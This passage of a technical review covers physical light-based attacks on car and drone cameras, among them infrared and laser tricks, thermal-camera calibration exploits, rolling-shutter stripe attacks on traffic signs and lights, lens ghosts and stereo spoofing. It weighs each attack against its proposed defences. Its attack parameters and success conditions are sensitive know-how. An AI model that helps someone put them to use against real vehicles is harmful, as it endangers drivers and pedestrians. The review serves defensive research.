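A more serious objection is that an infrared filter could weaken night vision, since Zimmer and colleagues point out that infrared light helps cameras find lane markings in the dark. The infrared studies don't measure how many markings or pedestrians a filtered camera would miss, so it's hard to judge whether the protection justifies the loss. Many security cameras move their filter aside at night, but a car that did this would lose its protection when infrared attacks work best. A car with several forward cameras could instead put a filter on one and use that camera for signs and traffic lights. Road signs reflect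 headlights strongly, so the filtered camera would probably still read them at night.

Putting an infrared-absorbing film on the signs seems less promising, because when Zimmer and colleagues tried it, the film made the signs considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

It's also unclear how many cars need a filter, because manufacturers rarely disclose whether their cameras have one. Zimmer and colleagues say that modern vehicles often lack filters, while Yuan and colleagues say that most commercial cameras have them. The 2021 Tesla test is good evidence for one model, but it doesn't settle the question for other cars or newer Teslas.

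### Looking for infrared light in the image

Software could look for traces of infrared light without changing the camera. Kühr and colleagues wrote a detector that finds overexposed areas and checks whether the pixels around them are brighter in red and blue than in green, which would indicate a magenta fringe. It detected 55 to 99 per cent of attacked images, depending on the test.

The rule raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images, but that is just 15 minutes of video at 30 frames per second. The images also came from one type of sensor and a few test scenes, whereas a real street may have pink neon signs and many other coloured lights. The rule would need adjusting for each sensor, since not all sensors record infrared light as magenta.

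Wang and colleagues proposed identifying infrared lamps by their lack of reflections. In their test, a visible magenta lamp cast a glow on a nearby wall, but the camera couldn't detect any glow from an infrared lamp. This can't be a general rule, because the laser attack depends on a camera recording infrared light reflected from a sign, and night-time security cameras also record reflected infrared light. A missing reflection might still help identify a weak lamp that shines directly into the camera.

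The grainy speckle that laser light produces is another possible clue. Sato and colleagues used it to detect 96 per cent of their attacks, but the method also flagged 6.7 per cent of normal cases. If that rate held on the road, a car would wrongly flag about one normal sign in 15. The method also wouldn't catch attacks that use ordinary lamps or LEDs, because their light doesn't produce strong speckle.

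To detect the attack, Zimmer and colleagues counted the separate shapes in each sign, since their patterns add many small ones. In images from a stationary camera, this cut the attack's success rate to about 2 per cent without causing errors on normal signs. The attack still succeeded in 25.3 per cent of images from a moving car. The team chose the cut-off using the same images and lowered it from 22 shapes to 9 for the moving car, so the results are probably optimistic. A pattern with fewer, larger blocks might also escape detection. Counting shapes still worked better than smoothing the image or adversarial training, which left the success rate above 60 per cent in simulation.

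A certified defence is supposed to provide a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on known signs of an attack. Sato and colleagues tested one called PatchCleanser, which covers one part of the image at a time and checks whether the model's label changes. If the attacker's patch is smaller than the cover, at least one position hides it completely, and the model can classify the object without the patch's influence.

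PatchCleanser's guarantee is mathematically sound, but it relies on a normal object keeping its label when part of it is covered, and traffic signs don't meet that condition. A dog is still recognisable with one leg hidden, but a speed-limit sign with its first digit hidden could be a 30, a 50 or an 80. PatchCleanser certified the wrong result in at least 33.5 per cent of cases, which included both attacked and normal signs. It offers even less protection against the patterned lamp, which changes the whole sign and so leaves no small patch to cover.

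### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect a different part of the infrared spectrum, at wavelengths of about 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres, which warm objects give off. Photons at these wavelengths have too little energy to free an electron in silicon, so the cameras use tiny sensors that warm up slightly when the radiation hits them. Some driver-assistance suppliers and self-driving companies use thermal cameras because they can find people in darkness and fog. The infrared cut-off filters in ordinary cameras do not protect thermal cameras from attacks.

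In *The Heat is On* (2026), Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues attacked three thermal cameras with a small heat lamp that gives off no visible light. They exploited how the cameras process heat images before any object detector receives them.

To hide a pedestrian, they used the step that converts thousands of possible heat values into 256 shades of grey. A common method limits how much of the range any one temperature can take up. In scenes with very varied temperatures, that limit has no effect and the conversion becomes a simple stretch from the coldest value to the hottest:

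*I*<sub>eq</sub> = *α* × 255 × (*I* − *I*<sub>min</sub>)/(*I*<sub>max</sub> − *I*<sub>min</sub>).

Here *I* is a pixel's original value, *I*<sub>min</sub> and *I*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest values in the image, and *α* is a constant that depends on the camera. Suppose the image ranges from 6,000 to 7,500 and a pedestrian's value is 7,250. Leaving *α* aside, the pedestrian's shade is 212 out of 255, which is nearly white. If a hot object raises the maximum to 16,000, the pedestrian's shade drops to 32 and the pedestrian almost blends into the background. The hot object doesn't have to be near the pedestrian, because it changes the scale for the whole image.

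The researchers created a false pedestrian by exploiting the thermal camera's calibration. The camera's pixel readings drift over time, so every few minutes its software calculates a new correction for each pixel. If a hot object stays in one place for long enough, the software treats its heat as a sensor error. After the object is gone, the camera keeps subtracting that heat, which leaves a dark patch in the shape of the object. A heat source shaped like a person can therefore leave a false pedestrian in the image for minutes.

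The team tested both attacks with cameras on a car moving at 40 km/h. The ranges and minimums in the table cover three object detectors.

| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | At least 91.8% |
| FLIR Boson | 100% | At least 55.1% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | At least 83.6% |

These results depend partly on favourable conditions. In the crossing tests, the researchers set the Boson camera so that its conversion became a simple stretch, to imitate a scene with a wide range of temperatures. They estimate that 19 to 32 per cent of images in a large driving dataset would produce this effect on their own, depending on the camera's settings. To create the false pedestrian, they held the heat source half a metre from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the Boson. On a road, an attacker would have to get very close to a stationary car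 to do this. The false pedestrian also stays the same size as the car drives on, while a real one would appear larger, so a tracker could be trained to reject it.

Light from the heat lamp can also reflect inside the camera's lens and produce a false pedestrian on the opposite side of the image. This worked in 61 to 100 per cent of images in stationary night-time tests at 1 to 2 metres. When the camera moved at 2.5 km/h, the rate fell to between 24 and 76 per cent.

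Combining the thermal camera with an ordinary one didn't solve the problem. When the researchers added simulated lens reflections to the thermal images, two fusion models detected the false pedestrian up to 98 and 91 per cent of the time, though it wasn't in the ordinary images. One likely reason is that these models rely more on the thermal image when the ordinary one shows little, as it often does at night.

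Bhupathiraju and colleagues developed a separate defence for each weakness. To keep pedestrians visible, the software ignores sudden spikes in the distribution of heat values when it sets the grey scale. With this defence, one detector found a pedestrian beside the heat lamp in 96.3 per cent of images at 20 metres and in all of them at 10 metres or less. To prevent false pedestrians after calibration, the software stops updating a pixel's correction if the correction has been rising for too long. This removed the false shape in a test with the Boson camera, and a real person who stood in view for five minutes remained detectable.

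The defence against lens reflections finds very hot areas and darkens the matching spot on the opposite side of the image. It removed every false pedestrian in the tests, but it might also darken a real pedestrian standing in that spot, and an attacker could try to cause this by choosing where to put the heat source. A safer version would mark the spot as uncertain and check it with another sensor before removing anything.

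## Pulsed light that draws stripes across the image

Drivers can't see near-infrared light because of its wavelength. They can also miss the flicker in visible light if it is fast enough, because the eye averages rapid changes into a steady glow. A camera with a rolling shutter records the same flicker as stripes.

### How a short pulse becomes a stripe

Suppose a camera starts exposing a new row every *t*<sub>row</sub> seconds, and each row collects light for *t*<sub>exp</sub> seconds. A lamp then comes on for *t*<sub>on</sub> seconds. A row records some of this pulse if its exposure starts before the pulse ends and finishes after the pulse begins. The earliest such row starts *t*<sub>exp</sub> before the pulse, and the last one starts just as the pulse ends. The height of the stripe, in rows, is therefore about

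*N* = (*t*<sub>on</sub> + *t*<sub>exp</sub>)/*t*<sub>row</sub>.

On a sensor with 1,000 rows that starts a new row every 20 microseconds, a 1-millisecond pulse produces a stripe 100 rows high, a tenth of the image, if the exposure is also 1 millisecond. Even an extremely short pulse would mark 50 rows, because the exposure sets that minimum. If the camera lengthens its exposure to 9 milliseconds at dusk, the same 1-millisecond pulse marks 500 rows, half the image.

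A long exposure also makes the stripe fainter. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, write the brightness of a pixel in column *x* and row *y* as

*I*(*x*, *y*) = *I*<sub>amb</sub>(*x*, *y*) + *I*<sub>sig</sub>(*x*, *y*)·*g*(*y*).

Here *I*<sub>amb</sub> is the image under ambient light alone, and *I*<sub>sig</sub> is the image under the attacker's lamp alone at full brightness. The factor *g*(*y*), which ranges from 0 to 1, is the lamp's average brightness while row *y* collects light. A longer exposure averages the flicker over more time, so neighbouring rows get similar values of *g* and the pattern blurs.

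Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues found in *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) that the height formula closely matched measurements from a webcam and a surveillance camera. Their laser produced stripes in all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, but not in an eighth camera, whose global shutter exposes every row at once. None of the eight was a car camera, but *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most vehicle cameras also have rolling shutters.

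### Stripes that hide objects

Köhler and colleagues wanted to hide objects from a detector by shining a pulsed laser into the camera. They recorded the resulting stripes in near-darkness and then added them digitally to driving and surveillance videos, producing about 7 million altered frames. The attacker in this scenario can't see the camera's images, so the stripes land at random heights and the attacker can't target a particular pedestrian or car.

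According to the paper's abstract, the attack hid up to 75 per cent of objects, but the detailed results show up to 90 per cent for SSD, a fast detector, and up to 65 per cent for the slower Faster R-CNN. An object counted as hidden if no box in the altered frame overlapped the original box by more than half. Some "hidden" objects may therefore have had a badly placed box, which could still make a car brake.

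Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones, even when the total light was the same. Detectors rely heavily on edges and fine detail, and each stripe adds edges.

The team tested the attack in a driving simulator, on a self-driving program that detected objects with a single camera. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the collision rate rose from 5 per cent to 67 per cent with SSD and to 47 per cent with Faster R-CNN. With a cyclist, it rose from 15 to 65 per cent with SSD and from 0 to 97 per cent with Faster R-CNN. Most of these percentages can't come from the 50 runs per scenario that the paper describes, so the exact rates are doubtful, but the increases are large. The simulated car had lidar but used it only to work out its own position.

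Adding stripes to finished video also leaves out how the camera would respond to the laser. A real camera might change its exposure or focus, which could strengthen or weaken the attack.

### Changing the colour of a traffic light

Infrared LEDs made a Tesla display a red light when the model traffic light in front of it looked unlit. Yan and colleagues instead tried to change the apparent colour of a lit traffic light by pointing a pulsed laser at the camera, so that in the image a red stripe fell across a green light, or a green stripe across a red one.

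A stripe that covered the whole traffic light barely affected the software's ability to find it. Stripes that covered only part of the light made it much harder to find, probably because they broke up its outline. An attacker would prefer the software to find the light but get its colour wrong, because a car with a detailed map can slow down when an expected traffic light is missing but gets no such warning when the colour is wrong.

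The team tested five cameras with a real traffic light at various distances, positions and angles. They used two recognition systems, one from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform, and one written for a competition run by the company Nexar. The table gives the share of test cases in which the intended error occurred.

| Camera | Red read as green, Apollo | Red read as green, Nexar | Green read as red, Apollo | Green read as red, Nexar |
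|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor believed to be in Teslas | 31.7% | 28.3% | 73.3% | 99.2% |
| Xiaomi dashcam | 32.5% | 14.8% | 17.2% | 64.0% |
| Hikvision dashcam | 15.4% | 1.2% | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| OPPO phone | 4.4% | 59.6% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| OpenMV board | 17.4% | 0% | 47.4% | 100% |

The paper's headline rates, 30 per cent for red read as green and 86.25 per cent for green read as red, are averages over the two systems for the first camera. The phone's average for red read as green was slightly higher, at 32 per cent. Across all the cameras and both systems, the averages are 20.5 per cent for red read as green and 53.9 per cent for green read as red. The paper's text gives the second average as 44.95 per cent, which doesn't match its table.

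The difference between the colours matters because reading red as green could send a car into crossing traffic, while reading green as red makes it stop when it should go. Yan and colleagues only partly explain the difference. When they varied the laser's power against Apollo, the red stripe worked across a continuous range, while the green stripe worked only at scattered levels with no obvious pattern, so an attacker who slightly misjudged the power would fail more often with the green stripe. This doesn't explain why the recognition software responds so differently to the two colours.

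In the same paper's simulated search on sample images, however, 22.6 per cent of the laser settings turned red into green, and only 9.6 per cent turned green into red.

The order also reversed when the car was moving. A researcher at the roadside, 40 to 80 metres away, aimed the laser by hand at a car moving at up to 20 km/h. The software read red as green in 16 of 38 trials (42.1 per cent) and green as red in 9 of 50 (18 per cent). The paper doesn't specify how many frames had to be wrong for a trial to count. Together, these results suggest that the stationary tests don't show which colour is generally easier to change. The laser's angle and the background also had a large effect.

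In the roadside tests, the researcher kept the laser on the camera in 77 of 88 trials. An easier test, with the laser mounted inside the car, produced errors across consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials, and the longest run of errors lasted more than a second. When the team replayed the best results in a simulator, Apollo's driving software began to brake or move less than half a second after the colour changed. In some runs the simulated car drove through a red light or stopped in the middle of the junction. Because the team replayed only the best results, the simulation shows that such outcomes are possible, but not how often they would happen.

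### Room light that looks steady

Sayles and colleagues changed the light falling on an object without interfering with the camera. People saw the object lit normally, but a phone camera recorded coloured stripes across it. They aimed to make a general image classifier give a particular wrong label.

The team computed the flicker from the brightness formula above, using Expectation over Transformation to allow for changes in viewpoint. They also averaged over every starting position of the stripes, because the lamp was not synchronised with the phone's camera. The classifier labelled a coffee mug as perfume in 84 per cent of 167 photographs with an exposure of 1/2,000 of a second, and in 72 per cent of 194 at 1/750 of a second. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

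The attacker can't choose just any wrong label, because each stripe runs straight across the object in a single colour. In simulation, the stripes caused a street sign to be labelled a monitor 99 per cent of the time, but a rifle to be labelled binoculars only 35 per cent of the time. The team first searched for labels that the stripes could easily produce, then chose its targets from those.

Sayles and colleagues intended the attack for indoor cameras, such as a smart doorbell, in dim or controlled light. Dim light helps the attack because the flickering lamp provides a larger share of the total light, but it also leads cameras to use longer exposures, which blur the stripes. The attack would therefore need a room dark enough for the lamp to provide much of the light but bright enough for the camera to use a short exposure.

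### Keeping the stripes still on a moving sign

On a road, the stripes also have to stay in place from frame to frame. If the flicker repeats at a slightly different rate from the camera's frames, the stripes drift up or down the image. With a row time of 20 microseconds and 30 frames per second, a mismatch of 0.1 per cent moves them about 50 rows per second.

Matching the two rates stops the stripes from drifting, but to put them in the right place the attacker also has to know when each frame begins, which the camera doesn't broadcast. The sign also moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. It looks three times as tall from 10 metres as from 30, so a pattern that fits it at one distance soon covers only part of it.

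Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, built GhostStripe to solve these problems. LEDs near a road sign light it with a flicker too fast for people to see. The basic version matches the camera's frame rate and tracks the approaching car to estimate the sign's size and position in the image. It can't control where the stripes start, so the attacker can't choose which wrong label the sign gets. The targeted version adds a sensor on the camera's power cable to detect the start of each frame.

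The team drove a car toward a stop sign at about 10 km/h in partly cloudy daytime weather, using a camera model from Apollo's reference design. The targeted version of the attack tried to get the sign classified as "priority road", which would mean the car has right of way. The shares of frames in the table are averages for patterns computed with full knowledge of the classifier.

| Flicker | Any wrong label | Most common or intended wrong label |
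|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Computed pattern without timing | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Frame start known, but car not tracked | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| Basic GhostStripe | 81.5% | About 50% |
| Targeted GhostStripe | At least 89.5% | 83.2% |

The widely quoted success rates of 94 and 97 per cent come from the best single run of each version. The averages depend on the timing. Without it, the classifier was wrong in over half the frames, but its output kept changing, which a system that compares several frames could detect.

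Knowing the classifier's internals mattered less during the drives. Black-box patterns, computed from the classifier's outputs alone, caused a wrong label in 73.4 per cent of frames with the basic version of the attack, and the attacker's chosen label in 82.4 per cent with the targeted version. But in a stationary test of the basic version, black-box patterns never changed the label of a yield sign, perhaps because of the sign's unusual triangular shape, while white-box patterns, computed using the classifier's internals, changed it in 54.8 per cent of frames.

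Exposure time again limited the targeted attack. In a scale-model test, it worked at all distances with exposures of 1/750 of a second or less, but failed at every distance at 1/250. This fits the stripe formula. Guo's camera reads a new row every 30 microseconds, so an exposure of 1/250 of a second spreads even the shortest pulse over 133 rows. A 75-centimetre sign 20 metres away is about 150 rows tall in that camera's image, which leaves almost no room for separate stripes.

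Distance and sunlight weakened the attack too. The targeted version produced the intended label in 46.7 per cent of frames when the full sign first came into view, at about 32 metres, and in over 80 per cent within 25 metres. Guo and colleagues say an attacker may need to avoid places where direct sun falls on the sign. They saw no clear effect of speed between 10 and 30 km/h.

The targeted version requires access to the car, for example during a service, and someone with that access might have simpler ways to interfere with the camera. The basic version doesn't need access to the car, but it requires the camera's specifications and a copy of its sign classifier. It can attack only one approaching car at a time. No driving software acted on the wrong labels, and the team didn't test whether people notice anything odd about the sign.

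### A printed patch that a laser switches on

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *L-HAWK*, used a laser to activate a printed patch beside the road. The patch was designed to have no effect on passing cars by itself. When they pointed the laser at one car's camera, a coloured stripe appeared across the patch in the image, and the two together misled the object detector. An ordinary adversarial patch affects every car that passes, so a driver or security system is more likely to discover it.

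The team optimised the patch and the stripe in alternation. In simplified form, they looked for the patch *δ* and stripe *t* that minimise

*α*·*ℓ*<sub>attack</sub>(*x*, *δ*, *t*) + *β*·*ℓ*<sub>benign</sub>(*x*, *δ*).

The first term is small when the model makes the intended error on image *x* with both patch and stripe present. The second is small when the model gives the correct answer with the patch alone. The weights *α* and *β* balance these goals. Other terms keep the patch printable and natural-looking.

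In digital tests, an attack counted as successful only if the model was right without the stripe and wrong with it. Across three object detectors, hiding attacks succeeded on 95.3 per cent of images, creating attacks on 94.9 per cent and altering attacks on 96.9 per cent. Attacks that altered the labels given by eight general image classifiers succeeded on 83.1 per cent.

In physical tests with four stationary cameras, the paper reports average success rates of 99.8 per cent for hiding, 88.4 per cent for creating and 90.3 per cent for altering, measured over the best 150 consecutive frames of each video. But these averages include tests with the laser off, where success meant that the patch did nothing. With the laser on, the rates were 99.6, 79.0 and 84.4 per cent.

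The paper's headline result is a success rate of 91.9 per cent with the laser 50 metres from a car moving at 5 km/h. The patch was never more than 15 metres ahead of the camera. The rate combines only the hiding and creating attacks, and uses the best 50 consecutive frames, about 1.7 seconds of video. Over the best 150 frames, the creating and altering attacks were much less reliable.

| Objective | Best 50 frames | Best 150 frames |
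|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 100% | 98.0% |
| Creating | 83.3% | 44.4% |
| Altering | 68.7% | 34.4% |

A separate test at higher speeds counted all the usable frames. As speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the success rate fell from 100 to 84 per cent for hiding, from 85.3 to 52 per cent for creating and from 69.3 to 32 per cent for altering. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of keeping the laser aimed at the camera. At 50 km/h, the car covered the last 14 metres in about a second, so each rate at that speed comes from only 25 frames.

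Hiding probably worked best because the green laser made a red stop sign harder to recognise even without the patch. Creating an object depends much more on which model is attacked. In the moving test, patches designed to create an object in either of two YOLO detectors never worked on Faster R-CNN.

Like a sticker, the patch stays at the roadside, where someone could find it. Three existing patch detectors found at least 99 per cent of activated patches but less than 5 per cent of inactive ones. A road crew's scanner might therefore miss the patch, while the targeted car could detect it during the attack if its computer was fast enough. Adversarial training reduced the share of images on which the attack succeeded from 94.4 to 41.6 per cent, but it also lowered the attacked detector's average precision from 45.4 to 34.5.

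### Changing the shutter

A global shutter removes the stripes. A laser pointed at the camera would then brighten the whole frame, which is ordinary blinding and easier to detect. Flickering light on a sign would tint the whole sign one colour in each frame, so an attacker could still try the simpler coloured-light attacks. Köhler and colleagues note that global shutters cost more because the sensor has to store the whole image while reading it out. Replacing the cameras in existing cars would cost much more.

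Yan and colleagues suggest keeping the rolling shutter but exposing the rows in random order. One pulse would then mark rows scattered across the image instead of a solid stripe. They simulated the effect on an image but didn't measure how well the recognition systems performed. Scattering should stop an attacker from colouring just the traffic light, but the scattered lines might still hide objects, since Köhler found that many thin stripes hide more objects than a few thick ones. Single-row lines might disappear when the software shrinks the image, or they might add enough false edges to confuse the detector.

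They also suggest starting each frame at a random row, so the stripe appears at a different height each time. The stripe might still hit the traffic light occasionally, but rarely in several consecutive frames. This would keep most neighbouring rows in their normal order, though moving objects could look broken where the first and last exposed rows meet. Neither design has a published test in a working car camera.

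A longer exposure would blur the stripes without requiring a new sensor. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026), a study of pulsed light that disrupts HDR fusion, notes that camera makers already use longer exposures to keep flickering LED lights visible. But a car at 50 km/h moves 5.6 centimetres during a 1/250-second exposure, enough to blur nearby objects. A longer exposure also lets each pulse reach more rows, and in Köhler's simulations more objects were hidden as a result.

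### Comparing frames and cameras

Software could try to detect these attacks by looking for a sudden change between consecutive frames. Köhler and colleagues tested this with standard measures of image similarity, setting the threshold so that normal driving raised no false alarms. In one setting, MS-SSIM, which compares frames at several scales, detected every blinding attack but only 6.55 per cent of the stripe attacks. Consecutive frames from a moving car already differ considerably, and thin stripes add little to the difference.

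The team had more success when they trained a few extra layers on top of an object detector to recognise the stripes. These layers classified at least 98.8 per cent of frames correctly and added almost no computing time. Depending on the detector, they raised between 0 and 11 false alarms in 3,560 test frames. At 30 frames per second, 11 false alarms would mean about one every 11 seconds, so a car should probably wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. The training and test stripes came from the same surveillance camera, so the layers might do worse on stripes from other cameras.

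A second camera could help, but only if the software compares the two. The stripes depend on exposure, row timing and field of view, and Guo and colleagues expect a pattern made for one camera to fail on another with different specifications. However, Apollo's traffic-light software gives priority to its telephoto camera and uses the wide-angle one as a backup, so an attacker could concentrate on the telephoto camera.

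The car would also need a rule for when the cameras disagree. If one detects a red light and the other a green one, stopping protects against a false green, but it would also let an attacker stop the car by creating a false red in either camera. In a Level 2 car, warning the driver and slowing gently would be a reasonable compromise, if the disagreement appears early enough in the approach.

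## Glare, flashes and lens reflections

The stripes from a pulsed laser spoil some rows of an image and leave the others readable. Other light disturbs the whole image or forms a false shape inside the lens. Low sun or the lights of a parked police car can cause some of these effects without an attacker.

### How one bright light darkens everything else

A bright light can hide an object by saturating the pixels around it, or by making the camera's automatic exposure darken the parts of the scene that the glare doesn't reach.

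Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, measured this darkening with a camera designed for automated driving. The brightness of the scene fell by roughly the factor

*γ* = *I*<sub>env</sub>/(*I* + *I*<sub>env</sub>),

where *I*<sub>env</sub> is the ambient light and *I* is the light that the attacker adds at the camera. If a lamp adds 90 lux on a street with 30 lux, the rest of the scene drops to a quarter of its normal brightness. At noon, with 40,000 lux, the same lamp darkens it by only about 0.2 per cent.

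*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015) describes an early test in which Jonathan Petit and colleagues shone light into a Mobileye C2-270, a driver-assistance camera. AutoConnectedCar's *Self-driving cars spoofed with light beams and $60 device* (2015) reports that steady light overexposed the image and hid the object in view. Bursts of light disrupted the camera's controls, and in some cases the camera never recovered. This could mean lasting damage, or only that the exposure never settled. InfoconDB's summary of Petit's talk, *Self-Driving and Connected Cars*, says these were laboratory experiments, so they don't show how a car would react.

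Software can usually detect blinding, as Köhler's frame comparison did, but the car then needs a backup. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) proposes switching to a verified backup module when the main one behaves abnormally, and tests its detection method against blinding of a depth camera on a small research car. The backup would need another sensor, since one that relies on the same blinded camera wouldn't help much.

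### Pulses too short to notice

People would usually notice a lamp bright enough to blind a camera. *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tries to avoid this with very short laser pulses. The eye averages light over time, so the brightness it perceives is

*I*<sub>eye</sub> = *D* × *I*<sub>source</sub>,

where *D* is the share of time that the laser is on. A camera row records the same pulse over a much shorter exposure, so the pulse stands out far more.

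An image classifier mislabelled a coffee mug in 85 per cent of 254 trials when the laser was on for 0.012 per cent of the time. Longer pulses, which kept the laser on for 0.84 per cent of the time, raised this to almost 98 per cent. According to the study's calculations, people wouldn't notice the shorter pulses from more than about 5 degrees off the camera's axis, or the longer ones from more than 15 degrees.

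Those angles come from a model of human vision, not a test with observers. If the laser is 10 metres away and the targeted car's driver has their eyes half a metre from the camera, the driver is only about 3 degrees off the beam's axis and might still see the light.

The success rates are also weak evidence of how well the attack would work on cars. The study used a laptop camera in a dark room, and the pulses worked by drawing rolling-shutter stripes. Darkness makes the image easiest to disturb, although the study calls it the hardest condition because people see the laser most easily then. Saturating the whole image takes far more light than drawing stripes. In earlier measurements the study cites, the diameter of the saturated area grew with roughly the cube root of the light's strength, so doubling the diameter would take about eight times as much light.

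### Ghosts inside the lens

Each glass surface in a lens reflects a little of the light that hits it. Some of this light bounces between surfaces and reaches the sensor in the wrong place, where it forms a faint patch called a ghost. Anti-reflection coatings weaken ghosts but don't remove them.

An attacker can use a ghost to put light over an object in the image without blocking the object itself. A projector pointed at a camera could cover a stop sign directly only if it stood in front of the sign, but its ghost can appear over the sign in the image while the projector stands to one side. The ghost also contains a small, coarse copy of the projected picture, because the projector sends out many separate beams of different colours.

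Automatic exposure makes the ghost more prominent. The camera records roughly *γ* × (scene + ghost), where *γ* is the exposure factor. A brighter projector strengthens the ghost and causes the camera to lower *γ*, which dims the real sign behind it.

Man and colleagues first tested an attacker who knew the camera but not the classifier. This attacker simply projected shrunken pictures of road signs. The table shows how often the classifier gave the label the attacker intended in the laboratory.

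| Distance from projector to camera | Creating a sign | Altering a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 10% | 0% |

The ghost image had a resolution of 32 by 32 blocks at 1 metre but only 2 by 2 at 5 metres. The classifier had eight sign classes, so always giving the same answer would match the intended sign about 12.5 per cent of the time. Compared with that baseline, the creation attack did little or no better than chance at 4 and 5 metres.

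An attacker who also knew the classifier's internals could compute patterns that worked much better, with a 100 per cent success rate for creating signs at 1 metre. The team then tested these patterns outdoors, with the camera on the bonnet of a car at a junction and the projector about 4 metres away. Altering a sign never worked at noon, but it worked in 51 per cent of trials at dusk, at 4,000 lux, and in 42.9 per cent at night.

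At dusk and at night, the attack could always make the classifier mistake the stop sign for a yield, added-lane or pedestrian sign. Its average success rate at night was exactly three in seven, which suggests that it never worked at night for the other four target labels.

These experiments mainly tested a classifier, on the assumption that an object detector would crop the right part of the image. In one demonstration, the detector YOLOv3 did find a stop sign in a ghost. But a ghost has to cover almost the whole sign to alter it, and the ghost shifts as the car moves, so attacking a moving car would be much harder.

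A lens hood blocks some light from outside the camera's view, but it can't stop a ghost whose source is in view, and it may narrow the view. A follow-up study, *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023), describes a method that checks whether a ghost overlaps a detected object and uses consistency across space and time to reduce false alarms. Its equal error rate, at which false alarms and missed attacks are equally likely, was 5 per cent at worst. At that rate, a car that checked every sign could wrongly flag one normal sign in 20.

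### Two lights that create a false distance

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing images from two lenses, much as people do with two eyes. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. Its distance is

*z* = *fb*/*s*,

where *f* is the focal length, *b* is the spacing between the lenses and *s* is the shift. The software first has to work out which spots in the two images belong to the same object.

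Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, exploited this matching step with two lights. One light looked brighter to the left lens and the other to the right. The software matched the two bright spots as one object, which made the shift too large and the object seem too close. If the lights are a distance *d* apart, the false object appears at

*z*<sub>false</sub> = *z* × *b*/(*b* + *d*).

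When a stereo camera's lenses are 12 centimetres apart, two lights 1 metre apart and 4 metres away create a false obstacle that seems to be 43 centimetres away. The lights' ghosts can cause a similar error when the software matches a ghost in one image with a ghost in the other.

The team tested two stereo cameras, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415, and a DJI drone. The paper reports that the attack on the drone works from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. However, the drone reacts only to obstacles within 6 metres, and when the attack was launched from 15 metres, the false obstacle appeared to be 16 metres away. At night, the attack could make a false obstacle appear within 6 metres of the drone when launched from up to 13 metres away.

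In one daytime test, the drone stopped in mid-air while its pilot was still steering it forward. In another flight mode, it veered off course to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there. The drone flew at only about 1 metre per second, and the attack could fail when ambient light exceeded 4,000 lux, a level far dimmer than direct sunlight.

The RealSense can also project an infrared pattern and measure distance from the way objects distort it. The false obstacle remained when the team switched on this form of sensor fusion, and Zhou and colleagues think their projectors washed out the pattern. Both methods of measuring distance depend on light reaching the same device, so the result is little evidence of whether the attack would work against fusion with radar or lidar. The team accepts that lidar data might defeat it.

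The tests did not include a car. A car with a stereo camera could be vulnerable in principle, but its lenses may be further apart, which would make the false object seem further away. With lenses 35 centimetres apart, the same lights 4 metres away would create a false obstacle at about 1 metre. The car might brake even if its radar detected nothing, as the Tesla did for a projected pedestrian.

### Emergency lights and unstable detections

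In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied flashing lights already common on roads, starting from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They found that emergency lights can make an object detector's confidence score for a car rise and fall repeatedly, an effect they first called EpileptiCar and later PaniCar.

The researchers used seven driver-assistance products to film cars carrying emergency lights. Two were built into Level 2 cars, a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed manufacturer. The other five were add-on cameras from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. The paper rates the add-ons as Level 1, but the functions it lists for them only detect and warn, which would make them Level 0.

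The team couldn't test the software inside these products, so it ran four public detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on video the products had recorded. In the Tesla footage, the detectors gave the car a confidence score above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights on, the scores from YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN dipped below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them.

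Flashing lights add flare to the image, which changes the apparent colours of the car. In one recording, the detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor showed that the lamp was flashing at the same rate. This is good evidence that the flashing caused the changes in confidence.

The type of light made a large difference. Faster R-CNN still gave the car a score above 0.9 in about 90 per cent of frames with a blue set of lights, but its score fell below 0.4 in about 20 per cent of frames with a red and blue set. The effect was strongest in the dark.

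Adding three common trackers didn't remove the dips. The paper reports the trackers' confidence scores but not how often they lost the car. Each flash cycle lasted about 0.8 seconds, so a tracker that kept an undetected car on its list for a full second could retain it through a dip. The dips might matter more before the tracker has added the car to its list.

The proposed remedy, Caracetamol, removes flare with a neural network, then runs a copy of the detector retrained on images with artificial emergency lights. It also runs the original detector on the unaltered image and combines the results, to avoid losing objects that the original finds. The table compares the original detectors with the retrained ones after flare removal, on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles.

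| Detector | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Detections above 0.5 before | Detections above 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 51% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.81 | 71% | 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.56 | 47% | 56% |

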